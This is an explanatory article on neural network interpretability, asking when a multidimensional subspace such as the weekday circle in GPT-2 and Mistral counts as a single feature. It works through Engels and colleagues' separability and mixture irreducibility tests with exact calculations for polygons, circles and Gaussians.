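# When Does a Multidimensional Subspace Count as a Single Feature? Irreducibility Tests for Neural Network Representations

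## What is a feature, and why might one need several dimensions?

Interpretability research tries to explain what a neural network computes by examining the numbers inside it. Each layer of a language model turns a piece of text into a long list of numbers called the activation vector. Researchers usually describe this vector as a sum of features, which are properties of the text that the network represents with more or less strength, such as being in French or mentioning a dog. Most work assumes that each feature has one direction and one number for its strength. Some structures in real models fit this description badly, which raises the question of when several dimensions together make up a single feature.

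The standard example is the days of the week. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, list GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B, two language models with public weights, as cases where the days form a circle. The activation vectors for the seven day names fall into seven clusters, in calendar order, around a ring in a plane. An idealized version puts Monday at angle zero on a circle of radius one and each later day a seventh of a turn further round:

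| Day | First coordinate | Second coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Tuesday | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| Wednesday | −0.22 | 0.97 |
| Thursday | −0.90 | 0.43 |
| Friday | −0.90 | −0.43 |
| Saturday | −0.22 | −0.97 |
| Sunday | 0.62 | −0.78 |

Neither column works as a "day" variable by itself. The first has the same value for Tuesday and Sunday. The second has a different value for each day, but the values don't follow the order of the week. From lowest to highest, they run Saturday, Sunday, Friday, Monday, Thursday, Tuesday, Wednesday.

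The ring could be one feature with two components, whose value is a point on the ring; two features, one per column; or seven features, each with its own direction and each active on its own day. Tuesday is the point (0.62, 0.78) in the first description, 0.62 of the first axis plus 0.78 of the second in the second, and one unit of the Tuesday direction in the third. All three give exactly the same activation vector, so we cannot choose between them by accuracy. Researchers disagree about which is right. *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) favours seven discrete features because the arcs between the days show little sign of encoding anything.

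### Directions, sums and superposition

A layer with only three neurons is enough to show how the sum works. Suppose the direction for "French text" is (1, 1, 0) and the direction for "mentions food" is (0, 1, 1). A French sentence about lunch might have strength 2 on the first feature and 1 on the second, which gives

2 × (1, 1, 0) + 1 × (0, 1, 1) = (2, 3, 1).

The middle neuron responds to both features, so neither can be read from that neuron alone. The weighted sums of the two directions fill a plane through the origin, which is a two-dimensional subspace. Any two non-parallel directions span a plane, so spanning one does not make French and food a single feature. If the weekday plane is a single feature, it must have some further property that makes it one.

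The general claim behind the example is the linear representation hypothesis. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gave it the form that most later work cites. Its two parts are that activation vectors decompose into features that make sense independently of one another, and that each feature corresponds to a direction. If features f₁, f₂, … have strengths x₁, x₂, … and directions W₁, W₂, …, the activation vector is x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …. The activation vector has to be linear in the strengths, but the strengths can depend on the text in any way, however complicated.

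Whether the hypothesis holds depends on which properties we take to be the features. For example, Lee and colleagues recount that in a model trained on records of the board game Othello, linear probes (weighted sums of the activations, fitted to predict some property) distinguished black stones from white with only 62 to 75% accuracy. The same kind of probe reached 99% when fitted to distinguish the current player's stones from the opponent's. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions of "feature" and tentatively chose a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. They conceded that this definition is slightly circular. It is also hard to apply to the weekdays, since a larger network might dedicate seven neurons to them, or two.

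A three-dimensional space has room for only three mutually perpendicular directions, and language models seem to need far more features than they have neurons. The superposition hypothesis, in the same paper, is that networks fit in the extra features by using directions that are only almost perpendicular. The number of these can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. Because the directions overlap slightly, one active feature makes others appear faintly active too, which is called interference.

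Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, show how two different colours can share a point when red, green and blue are represented in a plane. They place red at (1, 0), green at (−1/2, √3/2) and blue at (−1/2, −√3/2). A dark red, made of one third red with no green or blue, lands at (1/3, 0). A salmon pink with full red and two thirds each of green and blue lands on the same point, because the green and blue together cancel two thirds of the red. The clash disappears if each colour can use at most two of the three ingredients, but this limit rules out salmon and white. Superposition therefore works well when features are sparse, meaning that only a few are active on any one input.

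This matters for the weekday ring because superposition can also produce rings. Elhage and colleagues trained a toy network to represent five unrelated features in two dimensions. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, the network arranged the five directions as a pentagon. A polygon in a plane therefore does not prove that there is a two-dimensional feature. The toy result does not explain why the weekdays appear in calendar order, since unrelated features could go round the polygon in any order. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) attributes such ordered circles to correlations among one-dimensional features.

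Researchers mostly use sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to find features in real models. An SAE learns a large dictionary of directions. For each activation vector, it computes a strength for every direction, sets most of the strengths to zero, and rebuilds the vector by adding up the remaining directions, each scaled by its strength. Training rewards accurate rebuilding with few active directions. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) used an SAE to extract many interpretable features from a one-layer transformer, which is much smaller than today's language models.

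### One-dimensional is not the same as linear

The 2022 wording ran two claims together, as Chris Olah, one of its authors, acknowledged in a note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024). One claim is that every feature is a one-dimensional object. The other is that features behave linearly in the mathematical sense, and for this Olah gave two conditions:

- *Composition as addition.* When two features are present together, the activation vector is the sum of their separate contributions. A French sentence about Tuesday gets the French vector plus the Tuesday vector.
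- *Intensity as scaling.* When a feature is present more strongly, its contribution gets longer and keeps its direction.

A two-dimensional feature can meet both conditions. On the weekday ring, the angle encodes the day and the distance from the centre encodes how strongly the day is present. Each point on the ring then lies on a ray from the origin, and reducing the strength to zero shrinks the whole ring to a point. The second condition rules out some shapes. Lee and colleagues cite a recurrent network, an older type of language model, that stores a token's position in concentric layers. In that network, a longer vector represents a different position, so scaling changes the content instead of the intensity.

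Olah considered linearity more fundamental than one-dimensionality. Most interpretability methods can adapt with little change if some features turn out to be multidimensional, but nonlinear representations would reopen many questions, beginning with how to think about a network's weights. Olah's note also weakens a common argument for one-dimensional features, which is that linear probes work and that adding a fixed vector to the activations changes a model's behaviour as expected. Anyone who looks for "Tuesday" in the ring of days has already picked one ray, and that ray is a direction whether or not the whole ring is the real feature. Successful probing and steering therefore support linearity but don't show how many dimensions a feature has.

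Olah wrote the note in response to *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear* (2024), in which Joshua Engels and colleagues presented the weekday and month circles. They later renamed the paper *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, but the older use of "linear" to mean one-dimensional persists. Lee and colleagues separate a strong hypothesis, that all features are linear directions, from a weak one, that some are, and they count the weekday circle as evidence against the strong version. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, Yao, Li and Liu (2026) treat a one-dimensional feature as a line and a k-dimensional feature as a k-dimensional subspace, and find the same circle compatible with linearity. The two groups define "linear" differently but do not disagree about any measurement here.

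Olah left open a possible third condition, that a linear function should be able to approximately recover a feature's intensity. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) compares how many neurons a layer needs to store m features, of which at most k are active at once, with and without this condition. If any decoding method is allowed, a number proportional to k log(m/k) is enough. If a weighted sum must recover each feature, the number grows roughly with k². Nearby points on a ring are even harder to read this way, because their directions are almost parallel.

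### What depends on the count

This most directly affects any attempt to list what a network represents. *Geometry of Distributed Representations* (Bau, 2024) stresses that the *Toy Models* group eventually wanted to enumerate all of a model's features, hoping to become confident that it would never, for instance, deliberately deceive. Such a list needs a rule for what counts as one feature. Counting the weekdays separately rather than as one feature changes the total by at most six, but a continuous ring contains infinitely many rays, so a list that counted each ray as a feature would never end.

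Allowing features to have several dimensions also changes circuit diagrams, which show a computation as features (nodes) and the influences between them (arrows). The running example in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) is asking which day falls a given number of days after another. If the day is one two-dimensional feature, the diagram can have a single node for the starting day, and "two days later" rotates that feature by two sevenths of a circle. If each day is a separate feature, the diagram needs seven starting nodes and some way of covering the 49 combinations of starting day and delay (for delays of one to seven days). The two diagrams are different hypotheses about the algorithm, and the algorithms they describe could generalize differently.

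The same choice comes up with longer scales. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in fixed-width text. They found that the model represents the running count of characters on low-dimensional curved manifolds, which families of sparse features divide into discrete pieces. The count can be described as a single quantity moving along a curve or as many features that activate in turn as the line fills up.

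In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) call the number of directions in a dictionary the dictionary size, and the largest number active on any input the description length. On the idealized ring, using one direction per day gives a dictionary size of seven and a description length of one. Using the two axes instead takes four directions, because strengths in their theory cannot be negative and each axis needs a direction for either way along it. Up to two of these are active at a time, so the dictionary is smaller but the description length is greater. A dictionary that allowed whole planes as entries could store the ring as a single item, but their theory, like an ordinary SAE, allows only single directions.

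### The statistical tools

Irreducibility tests work on a distribution over activation vectors. To sample from it, researchers run the model on a collection of texts and record the activation vector at one layer each time. They choose both the layer and the texts, and Lee and colleagues argue that a claim about linear representation is well defined only for a stated model, layer, feature and dataset.

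Two coordinates of the cloud are independent if knowing one leaves the odds on the other unchanged. Mutual information measures how far they are from that. For each pair of values x and y, take the probability of seeing them together, divide it by the product of their separate probabilities, and take the logarithm to base 2. The average over all pairs, weighted by how often each occurs, is

I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) log₂ [ p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y)) ],

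and its unit is the bit. Two fair coins tossed separately show each of the four outcomes a quarter of the time. The ratio is always 1, its logarithm is 0, and the mutual information is 0 bits. If the second coin always copies the first, only two outcomes remain, each with probability one half. The ratio is then 2 and the mutual information is 1 bit. A second coin that agrees with the first three times out of four gives 0.19 bits.

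Whether two coordinates are independent depends on the choice of axes. If heads is +1 and tails is −1, the outcomes of two independent fair coins form the four corners of a square. Rotating the square by 45 degrees about the origin preserves all lengths and angles but moves the corners onto the axes, at about (1.41, 0), (0, 1.41), (−1.41, 0) and (0, −1.41). A first coordinate of 1.41 now guarantees that the second is 0, and the mutual information between the coordinates has risen from 0 bits to 1, although the coins haven't changed. A test for hidden independence therefore has to search over rotations.

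Rotations are examples of affine maps, which multiply every activation vector by a fixed invertible matrix and then add a fixed vector. Yao and colleagues point out that these maps preserve the dimension of a subspace but can change lengths and angles. An affine map can squash the weekday ring into an ellipse, but not into a line.

Principal components are the usual way to find a promising plane. The first is the direction in which the points vary most, the second is the direction of greatest variation perpendicular to the first, and so on. On the idealized ring, they identify the plane but don't single out any direction within it, because the seven points vary equally in all of them. Coordinates along principal components are always uncorrelated, but they can still be dependent. For example, the two columns of the weekday table have zero correlation, but the second column identifies the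 day, and the day determines the first column. If all seven days are equally common, the mutual information between the columns is therefore 1.95 bits.

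## What do the separability and mixture tests require?

*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud et al., 2025) proposes a property called irreducibility to distinguish a single multidimensional feature from several smaller ones that share a subspace. Roughly, a feature is irreducible if no choice of perpendicular axes splits it into two smaller features that are independent of each other or that never occur together.

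Both tests apply to a d-dimensional feature, defined as a function f that maps each input in some subset, where the feature is active, to a point in d-dimensional space. For the weekdays, the subset might be every day name in a body of text, and each value is a point in the plane. The frequencies of the values give a probability distribution p. Only inputs on which the feature is active count toward p, so text without day names doesn't affect the result.

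Definition 2 in the paper begins with a change of axes. Take a matrix R that rotates or reflects the space and a constant vector c, and write

f ↦ Rf + c = (a, b),

where a is the first k coordinates of the result and b is the remaining d − k. In a plane, a and b are one number each. The feature is reducible if some choice of R, c and k makes the distribution meet at least one of two conditions:

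- *Separable:* p(a, b) = p(a) p(b), which means that a and b are statistically independent.
- *Mixture:* p(a, b) = w p(a) δ(b) + (1 − w) p(a, b), with w strictly between 0 and 1. The symbol δ (the Dirac delta) puts all the probability at b = 0, so a share w of the values lies in the lower-dimensional set where only a varies. The two parts of the sum must be disjoint, meaning that they have no values in common.

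R can turn the space but not stretch it, a restriction that affects some verdicts.

Engels and colleagues give the latitude and longitude of place names as an example of a separable feature. The two numbers always occur together, but they count as two features because they are independent. Their independence is an idealization, since a town at 100 degrees west, for instance, must be north of the equator. South of the equator, that meridian crosses only ocean before it reaches Antarctica.

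Their example of a mixture is a one-hot encoding of dog breeds, in which each breed has its own direction and exactly one direction is active at a time. The encoding therefore splits into a "poodle" feature and a feature for all the other breeds.

The two conditions rule out different mistakes. If an analyst grouped French text and mentions of food into one plane, both would usually vary at once, and the analyst would need the separability condition to see that they are independent. The mixture condition detects features that share a plane but are never active together. Engels and colleagues explain that a truly multidimensional object should spread through its whole space. If many values in a plane fall on one line, that line is probably a separate one-dimensional feature.

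### Two readings of the mixture condition

The mixture equation has p(a, b) on both sides, so it can't mean literally what it states. Subtracting (1 − w) p(a, b) from each side and dividing by w leaves

p(a, b) = p(a) δ(b).

This puts every value at b = 0. A distribution of that kind is already separable, because a constant b is independent of everything, and the mixture condition would therefore add nothing. Engels, Liao and colleagues (2024) wrote the equation more carefully in the preprint, *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear*, where the two parts have separate names:

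p(a, b) = w p₁(a, b) + (1 − w) p₂(a, b), with p₁(a, b) = p₁(a) δ(b).

This repairs the algebra but leaves open what p₂ may look like. The two possible answers disagree about the weekdays. (What follows is an analysis of the definition, not a result from either version of the paper.)

If only p₁ has to be lower-dimensional and p₂ can be anything disjoint from it, then any finite set of points is a mixture, because p₁ can be a single point and p₂ the rest. For example, the idealized weekday ring is a regular heptagon with one day at each corner. We can shift the axes so that Monday lies on the line b = 0, then let p₁ be Monday alone, with w = 1/7, and p₂ be the other six days. The two parts are disjoint and p₁ lies on a line, so the heptagon is a mixture. Since a language model can receive only finitely many different texts of a given length, every multidimensional feature in it would strictly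 count as reducible. A continuous circle would not, because any line meets it in at most two points, and these have zero probability.

The stricter reading requires that a and b are never active together. Every value then has a = 0 or b = 0, so in a plane all the points must lie on two perpendicular lines. A line crosses a circle at most twice, so two lines can pass through at most four of the seven days, and the heptagon is not a mixture. It isn't separable either, because independent coordinates would put the points on a full rectangular grid, and such a grid can have at most four points if they all lie on a circle. The ideal heptagon is therefore irreducible on this reading, as is every regular polygon with five or more corners.

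The papers contain evidence for both readings. Engels and colleagues gloss "disjoint" as meaning that a and b cannot be active at the same time, which is the strict reading. But the preprint's example of a mixture works only on the loose reading. The example is a cloud of points in the plane together with some lines. Engels and colleagues split off one line as the lower-dimensional part, and the remainder still includes the two-dimensional cloud, which can't fit on a single perpendicular line.

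The strict reading also has a gap, because it considers only perpendicular axes and a plane can hold just two of them. If superposition placed seven one-hot day features in a plane, they would form the same heptagon as a single circular feature, and the definition would classify both as irreducible. It would also classify as irreducible the pentagon that Elhage and colleagues' toy network made from five unrelated features, whenever exactly one of the five is active.

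### Superposition with multidimensional features

Irreducibility has a specific job in the theory. The original superposition hypothesis gives each feature one direction, almost perpendicular to the others. Engels and colleagues replace each direction with a small subspace. Their multidimensional superposition hypothesis is that an activation vector x on input t is

x(t) = V₁f₁(t) + V₂f₂(t) + …,

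where each fᵢ is a sparse, low-dimensional, irreducible feature, and fᵢ(t) = 0 on inputs where that feature isn't active. Each Vᵢ is a matrix that places the feature's few coordinates in the full activation space. The weekday feature, for example, would have a matrix with two columns, one for each axis of its plane.

The hypothesis requires every pair of matrices to be almost perpendicular, or δ-orthogonal, where δ is a small number. Two matrices are δ-orthogonal if every unit vector in the space spanned by one has an inner product of at most δ in absolute value with every unit vector in the space spanned by the other.

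Without the word "irreducible", the hypothesis would barely constrain which features exist. You could merge French and food into one two-dimensional feature, or merge all features into one, and the sum would still be correct. The preprint also required any set of features to be mutually independent on the inputs where all of them are active. The published statement of the hypothesis omits this requirement, although the sentence introducing the hypothesis still mentions independence.

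Higher-dimensional features take up more room. A space of d dimensions can fit about e^(Cdδ²) almost perpendicular directions, where C is a constant. For subspaces of up to m dimensions, Engels and colleagues prove that at least (1/m) e^(Cdδ²/m²) will fit. If Cdδ² = 40 in both formulas, they give about 2 × 10¹⁷ directions but a guaranteed minimum of only about 11,000 planes. In the preprint, they conclude from this that models would use multidimensional features only where they are needed. The proof doesn't establish that, because it gives a minimum number of subspaces that fit, not a maximum. The published version adds an upper bound, but the gap between the two bounds is still exponentially large.

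### Measuring degrees of reducibility

Because of noise and limited samples, neither condition holds exactly in real activations. For example, even the slightest noise spreads each corner of a heptagon into a small cloud. No line then contains a positive share of the points, so the heptagon is no longer a mixture, even on the loose reading. Engels and colleagues therefore replace the yes-or-no conditions with two numbers, which they concede give a "possibly subjective" degree of reducibility.

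The separability index is the smallest mutual information between a and b over all permitted splits:

S(f) = min I(a; b).

A value of 0 bits means that some pair of axes makes the two parts independent, and a high value means that they are strongly dependent for every pair of axes. The shift c doesn't affect the value, because adding a constant to one coordinate doesn't change its mutual information with the other.

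The ε-mixture index is

M_ε(f) = max P( |v·f + c| < ε √E[(v·f + c)²] ),

where the maximum is over all directions v and offsets c, P is the share of values, and E is the average over all values. In a plane, the inequality picks out a band between two parallel lines. The index is the largest share of points that any such band contains, so a high value suggests a mixture.

The square root sets the width of the band. It is the root-mean-square distance of all the points from the band's centre line (times the length of v). Without it, we could put every point inside the band by making v very short. It also makes a band near the edge of a cloud wider than one through the middle, because the points are further from its centre line on average.

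For instance, suppose a candidate two-dimensional feature is actually two features on perpendicular axes, one active on 60% of inputs and the other on the remaining 40%. *Notes on Geometry Papers*, a set of reading notes, shows that a narrow band along the more common axis then gives an index of about 0.60. The features' strengths have to vary, because if each feature always had the same strength, there would be only two points, and a band along the line joining them would give an index of 1.

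The index measures the share w in the lower-dimensional part, regardless of how the rest is arranged, so it is a graded version of the loose reading. It works well for one-hot encodings that have all the dimensions they need. Ten equally common dog breeds form ten corners in a nine-dimensional space, where a flat eight-dimensional slice can pass through nine of them, giving an index of at least 0.9. The seven days of the week score much lower when they all share a plane, because a line can pass through only two of them.

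### How the procedures work in a plane

A single angle fixes a rotation in two dimensions, so Engels and colleagues estimate the separability index by trying 1,000 angles. They subtract the mean and rescale the points so that the two coordinates have an average variance of 1. They then clip the data to a 6-by-6 square around the origin and divide the square into a 40-by-40 grid. At each angle, the share of points in each cell estimates p(a, b), and the row and column totals estimate p(a) and p(b). They compute the mutual information from these estimates and take the lowest value over the 1,000 angles as the index.

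The grid introduces two opposing errors. Merging nearby values lowers the estimate by discarding information. For continuous variables, *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (2018) shows that the true mutual information is the supremum over all ways of dividing the values into bins, so with unlimited data any particular grid gives at most the true value. A small sample raises the estimate, because a few points scattered over 1,600 cells form accidental patterns. *On the Theory and Algorithm for rigorous discretization* (2014) points out that the estimate from N observations can fall anywhere between 0 and log N, depending on the size of the bins, whatever the true value is. It reaches log N when every point has its own row and column, so each coordinate appears to identify the other perfectly. With 40 rows, the estimate can't exceed log₂ 40, or 5.3 bits.

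The mixture index needs a search over both the direction and the position of the band. Engels and colleagues use gradient descent, which improves a guess by small steps in whichever direction helps most. A plain count of points doesn't suit this method, because a tiny movement of the band usually leaves the count unchanged and so gives no hint about where to go next. They therefore give each point partial credit:

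σ( (ε − r) / T ),

where r is the point's distance from the centre line divided by the root-mean-square distance, and σ is a smooth S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. With ε = 0.1 and T = 0.1, a point on the centre line earns 0.73 and a point at r = 0.3 earns 0.12. T falls steadily from 1 to 0 over 10,000 steps, and the credit sharpens into an ordinary count. The search can settle on a good band that isn't the best one, in which case the reported index is too low.

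Engels and colleagues tried both procedures on four artificial clouds of points:

| Cloud | Mixture index | Separability index (bits) | Their reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.640 | 0.369 | Likely a mixture; medium separability |
| b | 0.178 | 2.683 | Neither |
| c | 0.079 | 0.116 | Likely separable |
| d | 0.259 | 0.254 | Likely a mixture and likely separable |

Only b is classified as irreducible. A subheading under the plots also labels d "irreducible", but this looks like a mistake, since the main caption describes d as reducible on both counts. For c and d, any value below 0.5 bits is treated as a sign of separability, yet a, at 0.369 bits, is labeled only "medium". No cutoff is given for the mixture index, but the verdicts imply one between 0.178, which is considered low, and 0.259, which is considered high. Several simple shapes fall within this narrow gap or just above it.

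### Worked examples without noise

We can calculate both indices exactly for idealized shapes and see what changes their values. Each polygon below is regular with equally likely corners, the points on the circle are uniformly distributed, and ε is 0.1, the value Engels and colleagues used for the weekdays.

| Shape | Separability index (bits) | Mixture index |
|---|---|---|
| Triangle | 0.92 | 0.67 |
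| Square | 0 | 0.50 |
| Heptagon | 1.95 | 0.29 |
| Circle | Infinite (about 2.45 on the 40-by-40 grid) | 0.22 |
| Gaussian | 0 | 0.08 |

The polygon calculations use entropy, the average number of bits needed to identify a value. Identifying one of n equally likely corners takes log₂ n bits. The mutual information between two coordinates is the sum of their entropies minus the entropy of the pair.

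**Triangle.** Put the corners at (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The second coordinate identifies the corner, so its entropy is log₂ 3 = 1.585 bits, and so is the entropy of the pair. These cancel, and the mutual information equals the entropy of the first coordinate. That coordinate can't distinguish between the two corners at −0.5, which leaves one bit undecided in two cases out of three:

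1.585 − 2/3 = 0.918 bits.

At angles where no two corners line up, the mutual information is the full 1.585 bits, so 0.918 is the minimum and the triangle isn't separable. It is still a mixture, because one line passes through two of the three corners, which gives a mixture index of 2/3. A perpendicular line passes through the third corner, so the triangle also meets the strict reading. A one-hot encoding of three dog breeds has this shape.

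The four corners of a square correspond to the outcomes of two independent coin tosses, so the separability index is 0. Any line through two corners contains half the points, so the mixture index is 0.5. If the square is rotated by 45 degrees, each corner has only one nonzero coordinate, so the square is separable along its sides and a mixture along its diagonals. The definition classifies it as reducible either way but doesn't determine which pair of features it is made of.

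**Heptagon.** The 1.95 bits between the two columns of the weekday table reflect ties in the first column, where Tuesday matches Sunday, Wednesday matches Saturday and Thursday matches Friday. Six of the seven days therefore have a partner, and each leaves one bit undecided:

log₂ 7 − 6/7 = 2.807 − 0.857 = 1.950 bits.

No angle gives a lower score. Two days share a value on a coordinate only when that coordinate's axis is one of the heptagon's lines of symmetry, and no two of these lines are perpendicular, so the other coordinate always identifies the day. The real weekday plane that Engels and colleagues extracted from GPT-2 small scored 0.95 bits, about half as much.

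The result depends on exact symmetry. *Spokes, not a Ring* reports gaps of between 44 and 60 degrees between neighbouring days in Llama-3.1-8B, whereas the gaps in a regular heptagon are all 51.4 degrees. In an irregular heptagon, we can in general line up only one pair of days at a time, so the exact index is 2.807 − 2/7 = 2.52 bits, no matter how slight the irregularity is. The grid makes this change less abrupt because days less than a cell apart usually count as equal.

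Adding or removing a corner has an even larger effect. The hexagon scores 0.92 bits and the octagon 1.00, about half as much as the heptagon. A polygon with an even number of corners can have ties along both axes at once. The octagon, for example, can be turned so that each coordinate takes four equally likely values, which gives 2 + 2 − 3 = 1 bit. For the same reason, twelve months evenly spaced around a circle score 1.58 bits, less than the seven days, even though twelve points come closer to a continuous ring, so a higher separability index doesn't mean a rounder shape for clean points like these.

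The heptagon's mixture index is at least 2/7, or 0.286, because a line can always pass through two of the days. At ε = 0.1, no band contains a third. The index rises to 3/7, or 0.43, once ε exceeds about 0.175, because a band can then contain Monday and its two neighbours. Their first coordinates are 1, 0.62 and 0.62, so a band centred on 0.81 needs a half-width of 0.19 to contain all three. The root-mean-square distance from that centre line is √(0.5 + 0.81²) = 1.08, which gives the threshold of 0.19/1.08. Even 0.286 is above the 0.259 that Engels and colleagues took as a sign of a mixture in cloud d, so by that standard a perfect weekday heptagon would also be a likely mixture.

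**Circle.** If x is the first coordinate of a point on a circle of radius one, the second must be √(1 − x²) or −√(1 − x²), so x determines the second coordinate's size exactly, but not its sign. Bian and Bollt (2025) prove in *The problem of infinite information flow* that mutual information is infinite whenever one variable determines another that varies over a continuum. The mutual information between the two coordinates is therefore infinite at every angle, and so is the exact separability index.

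A computer still reports a finite number, because it sorts the points into bins. *Equitability, mutual information, and the maximal information coefficient* (2013) describes estimates from a simple grid as "naive". On the 40-by-40 grid, with unlimited data, each coordinate of the circle has an entropy of 4.21 bits and the pair has 5.97, giving

4.21 + 4.21 − 5.97 = 2.45 bits.

A 20-by-20 grid would give about 1.3 bits and an 80-by-80 grid about 3.0. Once the cells are small enough, each halving of their width adds about one bit, which matches the growth that Bian and Bollt derive for a continuous variable paired with a copy of itself. The circle's measured mutual information therefore depends partly on the grid's resolution, while the heptagon's can't exceed log₂ 7 = 2.81 bits on any grid.

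The circle's mixture index is finite. A band through the centre has a half-width of 0.1 × √0.5 = 0.071, and the share of the circle inside it is

(2/π) × arcsin(0.071) = 0.045.

We can do much better at the edge, where the circle runs almost parallel to the band. Place the centre line at a distance of 0.887 from the middle of the circle. The half-width is now 0.1 × √(0.5 + 0.887²) = 0.113, so the band reaches from 0.773 to the very edge at 1. It contains

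arccos(0.773)/π = 0.219

of the circle, almost five times as much. Engels and colleagues' cloud b has similar scores, 0.178 and 2.683 bits, and the band that their search found for it also lies at the edge of the cloud. So even a perfectly smooth ring has about a fifth of its points in one narrow band, and an index near 0.2 shouldn't be taken as evidence that a smaller feature is hiding there.

**Gaussian.** A Gaussian cloud is densest in the middle and thins out in every direction, with elliptical contours. Suppose its two coordinates each have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.6. For Gaussian variables with correlation ρ, the mutual information is −½ log₂(1 − ρ²), which is 0.32 bits here. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees to align them with the ellipse gives uncorrelated coordinates with variances 1.6 and 0.4. Unlike the coordinates of the weekday ring, jointly Gaussian coordinates are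 independent whenever they are uncorrelated, so the mutual information falls to 0. Rotating to principal components has the same effect on any Gaussian in any number of dimensions, so every multidimensional Gaussian is separable.

The mixture index does not detect this. The best band runs through the centre and contains only 8% of the points, the lowest share in the table, though almost the same as for cloud c. A low mixture index alone therefore does not show that a feature is irreducible.

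The independent parts of a Gaussian need not be meaningful either. If the two coordinates were standardized height and weight, the coordinates along the 45-degree axes would be proportional to their sum and difference. If the cloud were perfectly round, every pair of perpendicular axes would be independent, so the test could not identify a unique pair.

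## What did the tests find in language models?

The separability and mixture tests need points in a plane, but even GPT-2 small has a 768-dimensional activation space, which contains infinitely many planes. Engels and colleagues used SAEs to find candidate planes. Each entry in an SAE's dictionary is a single direction, so they looked for two-dimensional features among groups of directions.

### From a dictionary to a plane

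The search has four steps:

1. *Cluster.* Group the dictionary directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for directions that coincide, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones.
2. *Rebuild.* Run each activation vector through the SAE, set the strength of every direction outside the cluster to zero, and add up the rest. Skip the vector if no direction in the cluster is active.
3. *Project.* Find the principal components of the rebuilt vectors, and project the vectors onto components 1 and 2, then 2 and 3, 3 and 4, and 4 and 5 (fewer pairs for a small cluster).
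4. *Score.* Compute both indices in each plane and average each index over the planes.

Engels and colleagues argue that an irreducible feature should appear as a cluster. If the dictionary had only two directions for a two-dimensional feature, both would often have to be active together, since otherwise the feature would be a mixture. The sparsity penalty discourages joint activation, so training should favour many directions spread through the plane, with only a few active on any input. Neighbouring directions would then be similar enough for step 1 to link them.

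In a test on artificial data with two circles in perpendicular planes, the method recovered both circles almost exactly. This was an easy case, because each point came from only one circle and the algorithm was set to form two clusters.

Even if the argument is right, some clusters may be reducible, because separate one-dimensional features with related meanings could also have similar directions. This is why step 4 is needed. There is also evidence that step 1 can miss features. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) took three SAE features each for colours, days and temperature in Llama 3.1 8B and compared five measures of how closely two features are related. Cosine similarity failed to sort the nine features into the right three groups, while two measures based on which features are active together did much better. The test was small,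 but the reason for the failure applies more generally. Directions that span a plane can be almost perpendicular to each other, and directions for distant parts of a curve don't have to be similar.

Step 4 is a shortcut that averages over at most four planes, instead of taking the minimum over every way of splitting the whole feature as the definition does. A cluster with a perfect ring in one plane and noise in the other three gets a score that mostly reflects the noise.

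### Results in GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B

| | GPT-2 small | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Layer | 7 | 8 |
| Dictionary directions | About 25,000 | 65,536 |
| Clusters | 1,000 | About 2,700 |
| Clusters inspected by eye | About 500 | About 2,000 |
| Circles found | Days, months, years of the 20th century | Days, months |
| Index scores reported | Yes | No |

For GPT-2, Engels and colleagues used an SAE that Joseph Bloom had published and grouped its directions with spectral clustering, which divides items into a preset number of groups. Mistral's dictionary was too large for this method, so they linked each direction to its two nearest neighbours, removed every link with a cosine similarity below 0.5, and treated each connected group as a cluster. These clusters had between 2 and 1,000 members.

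All five circles run in calendar order. The Mistral circles also include "weekend", between Saturday and Sunday, and "winter", between December and January.

Engels and colleagues found three clear circles among roughly 500 inspected clusters in GPT-2 and two among roughly 2,000 in Mistral, where they found no other "obviously interesting and clearly irreducible features". They don't know why they found so few. They may have failed to interpret some high-scoring clusters, the clustering may be too weak, most multidimensional features may have more than two dimensions, or such features may be rare.

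The clusters also depend on the threshold. When the researchers varied the cutoff for Mistral, a low value merged everything into one cluster and a high value left each direction on its own. The weekday cluster appeared only in between, in a range they call reasonably stable. However, they could recognize that range only because they already knew which cluster they were looking for, and they would not know this for an unknown feature.

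### What the rankings show

Engels and colleagues ranked the GPT-2 clusters by the separability index multiplied by one minus the mixture index. Weekdays came 9th out of 1,000, years 15th and months 28th. If the ranks were random, the chance of all three landing in the top 28 would be about 1 in 50,000.

They also tried a second method, which sorts the clusters on each index and scores each cluster by its minimum position in the two lists. Weekdays then came 8th and years 12th, but months fell to 105th. If position 1 is the best, months can't have been higher than 53rd on either index, because the top 52 places in the two lists hold at most 104 clusters.

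So the indices respond to something that these clusters share. But Engels and colleagues had already picked out the three clusters by eye because they looked like rings, and a ring tends to have a high separability index. They acknowledge the manual selection on their conference poster: "Our manually identified clusters score highly!" The result shows that the indices can detect rings, but not that a high-scoring cluster is a single feature.

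The product score is useful as a filter, because the top 28 of the 1,000 clusters include all three known circles. The other 25 are not among the known circles, and eight of them rank above the weekdays.

Little is known about those eight. Engels and colleagues plotted roughly the top ten and discuss two besides the weekdays, one for the token "such" and one for the token "B". In both, the points group partly by the next token in the text. Engels and colleagues suggest that these clusters may represent belief states, the model's expectations about upcoming text, which other researchers had found in toy transformers. If so, they could be real multidimensional features with no familiar shape.

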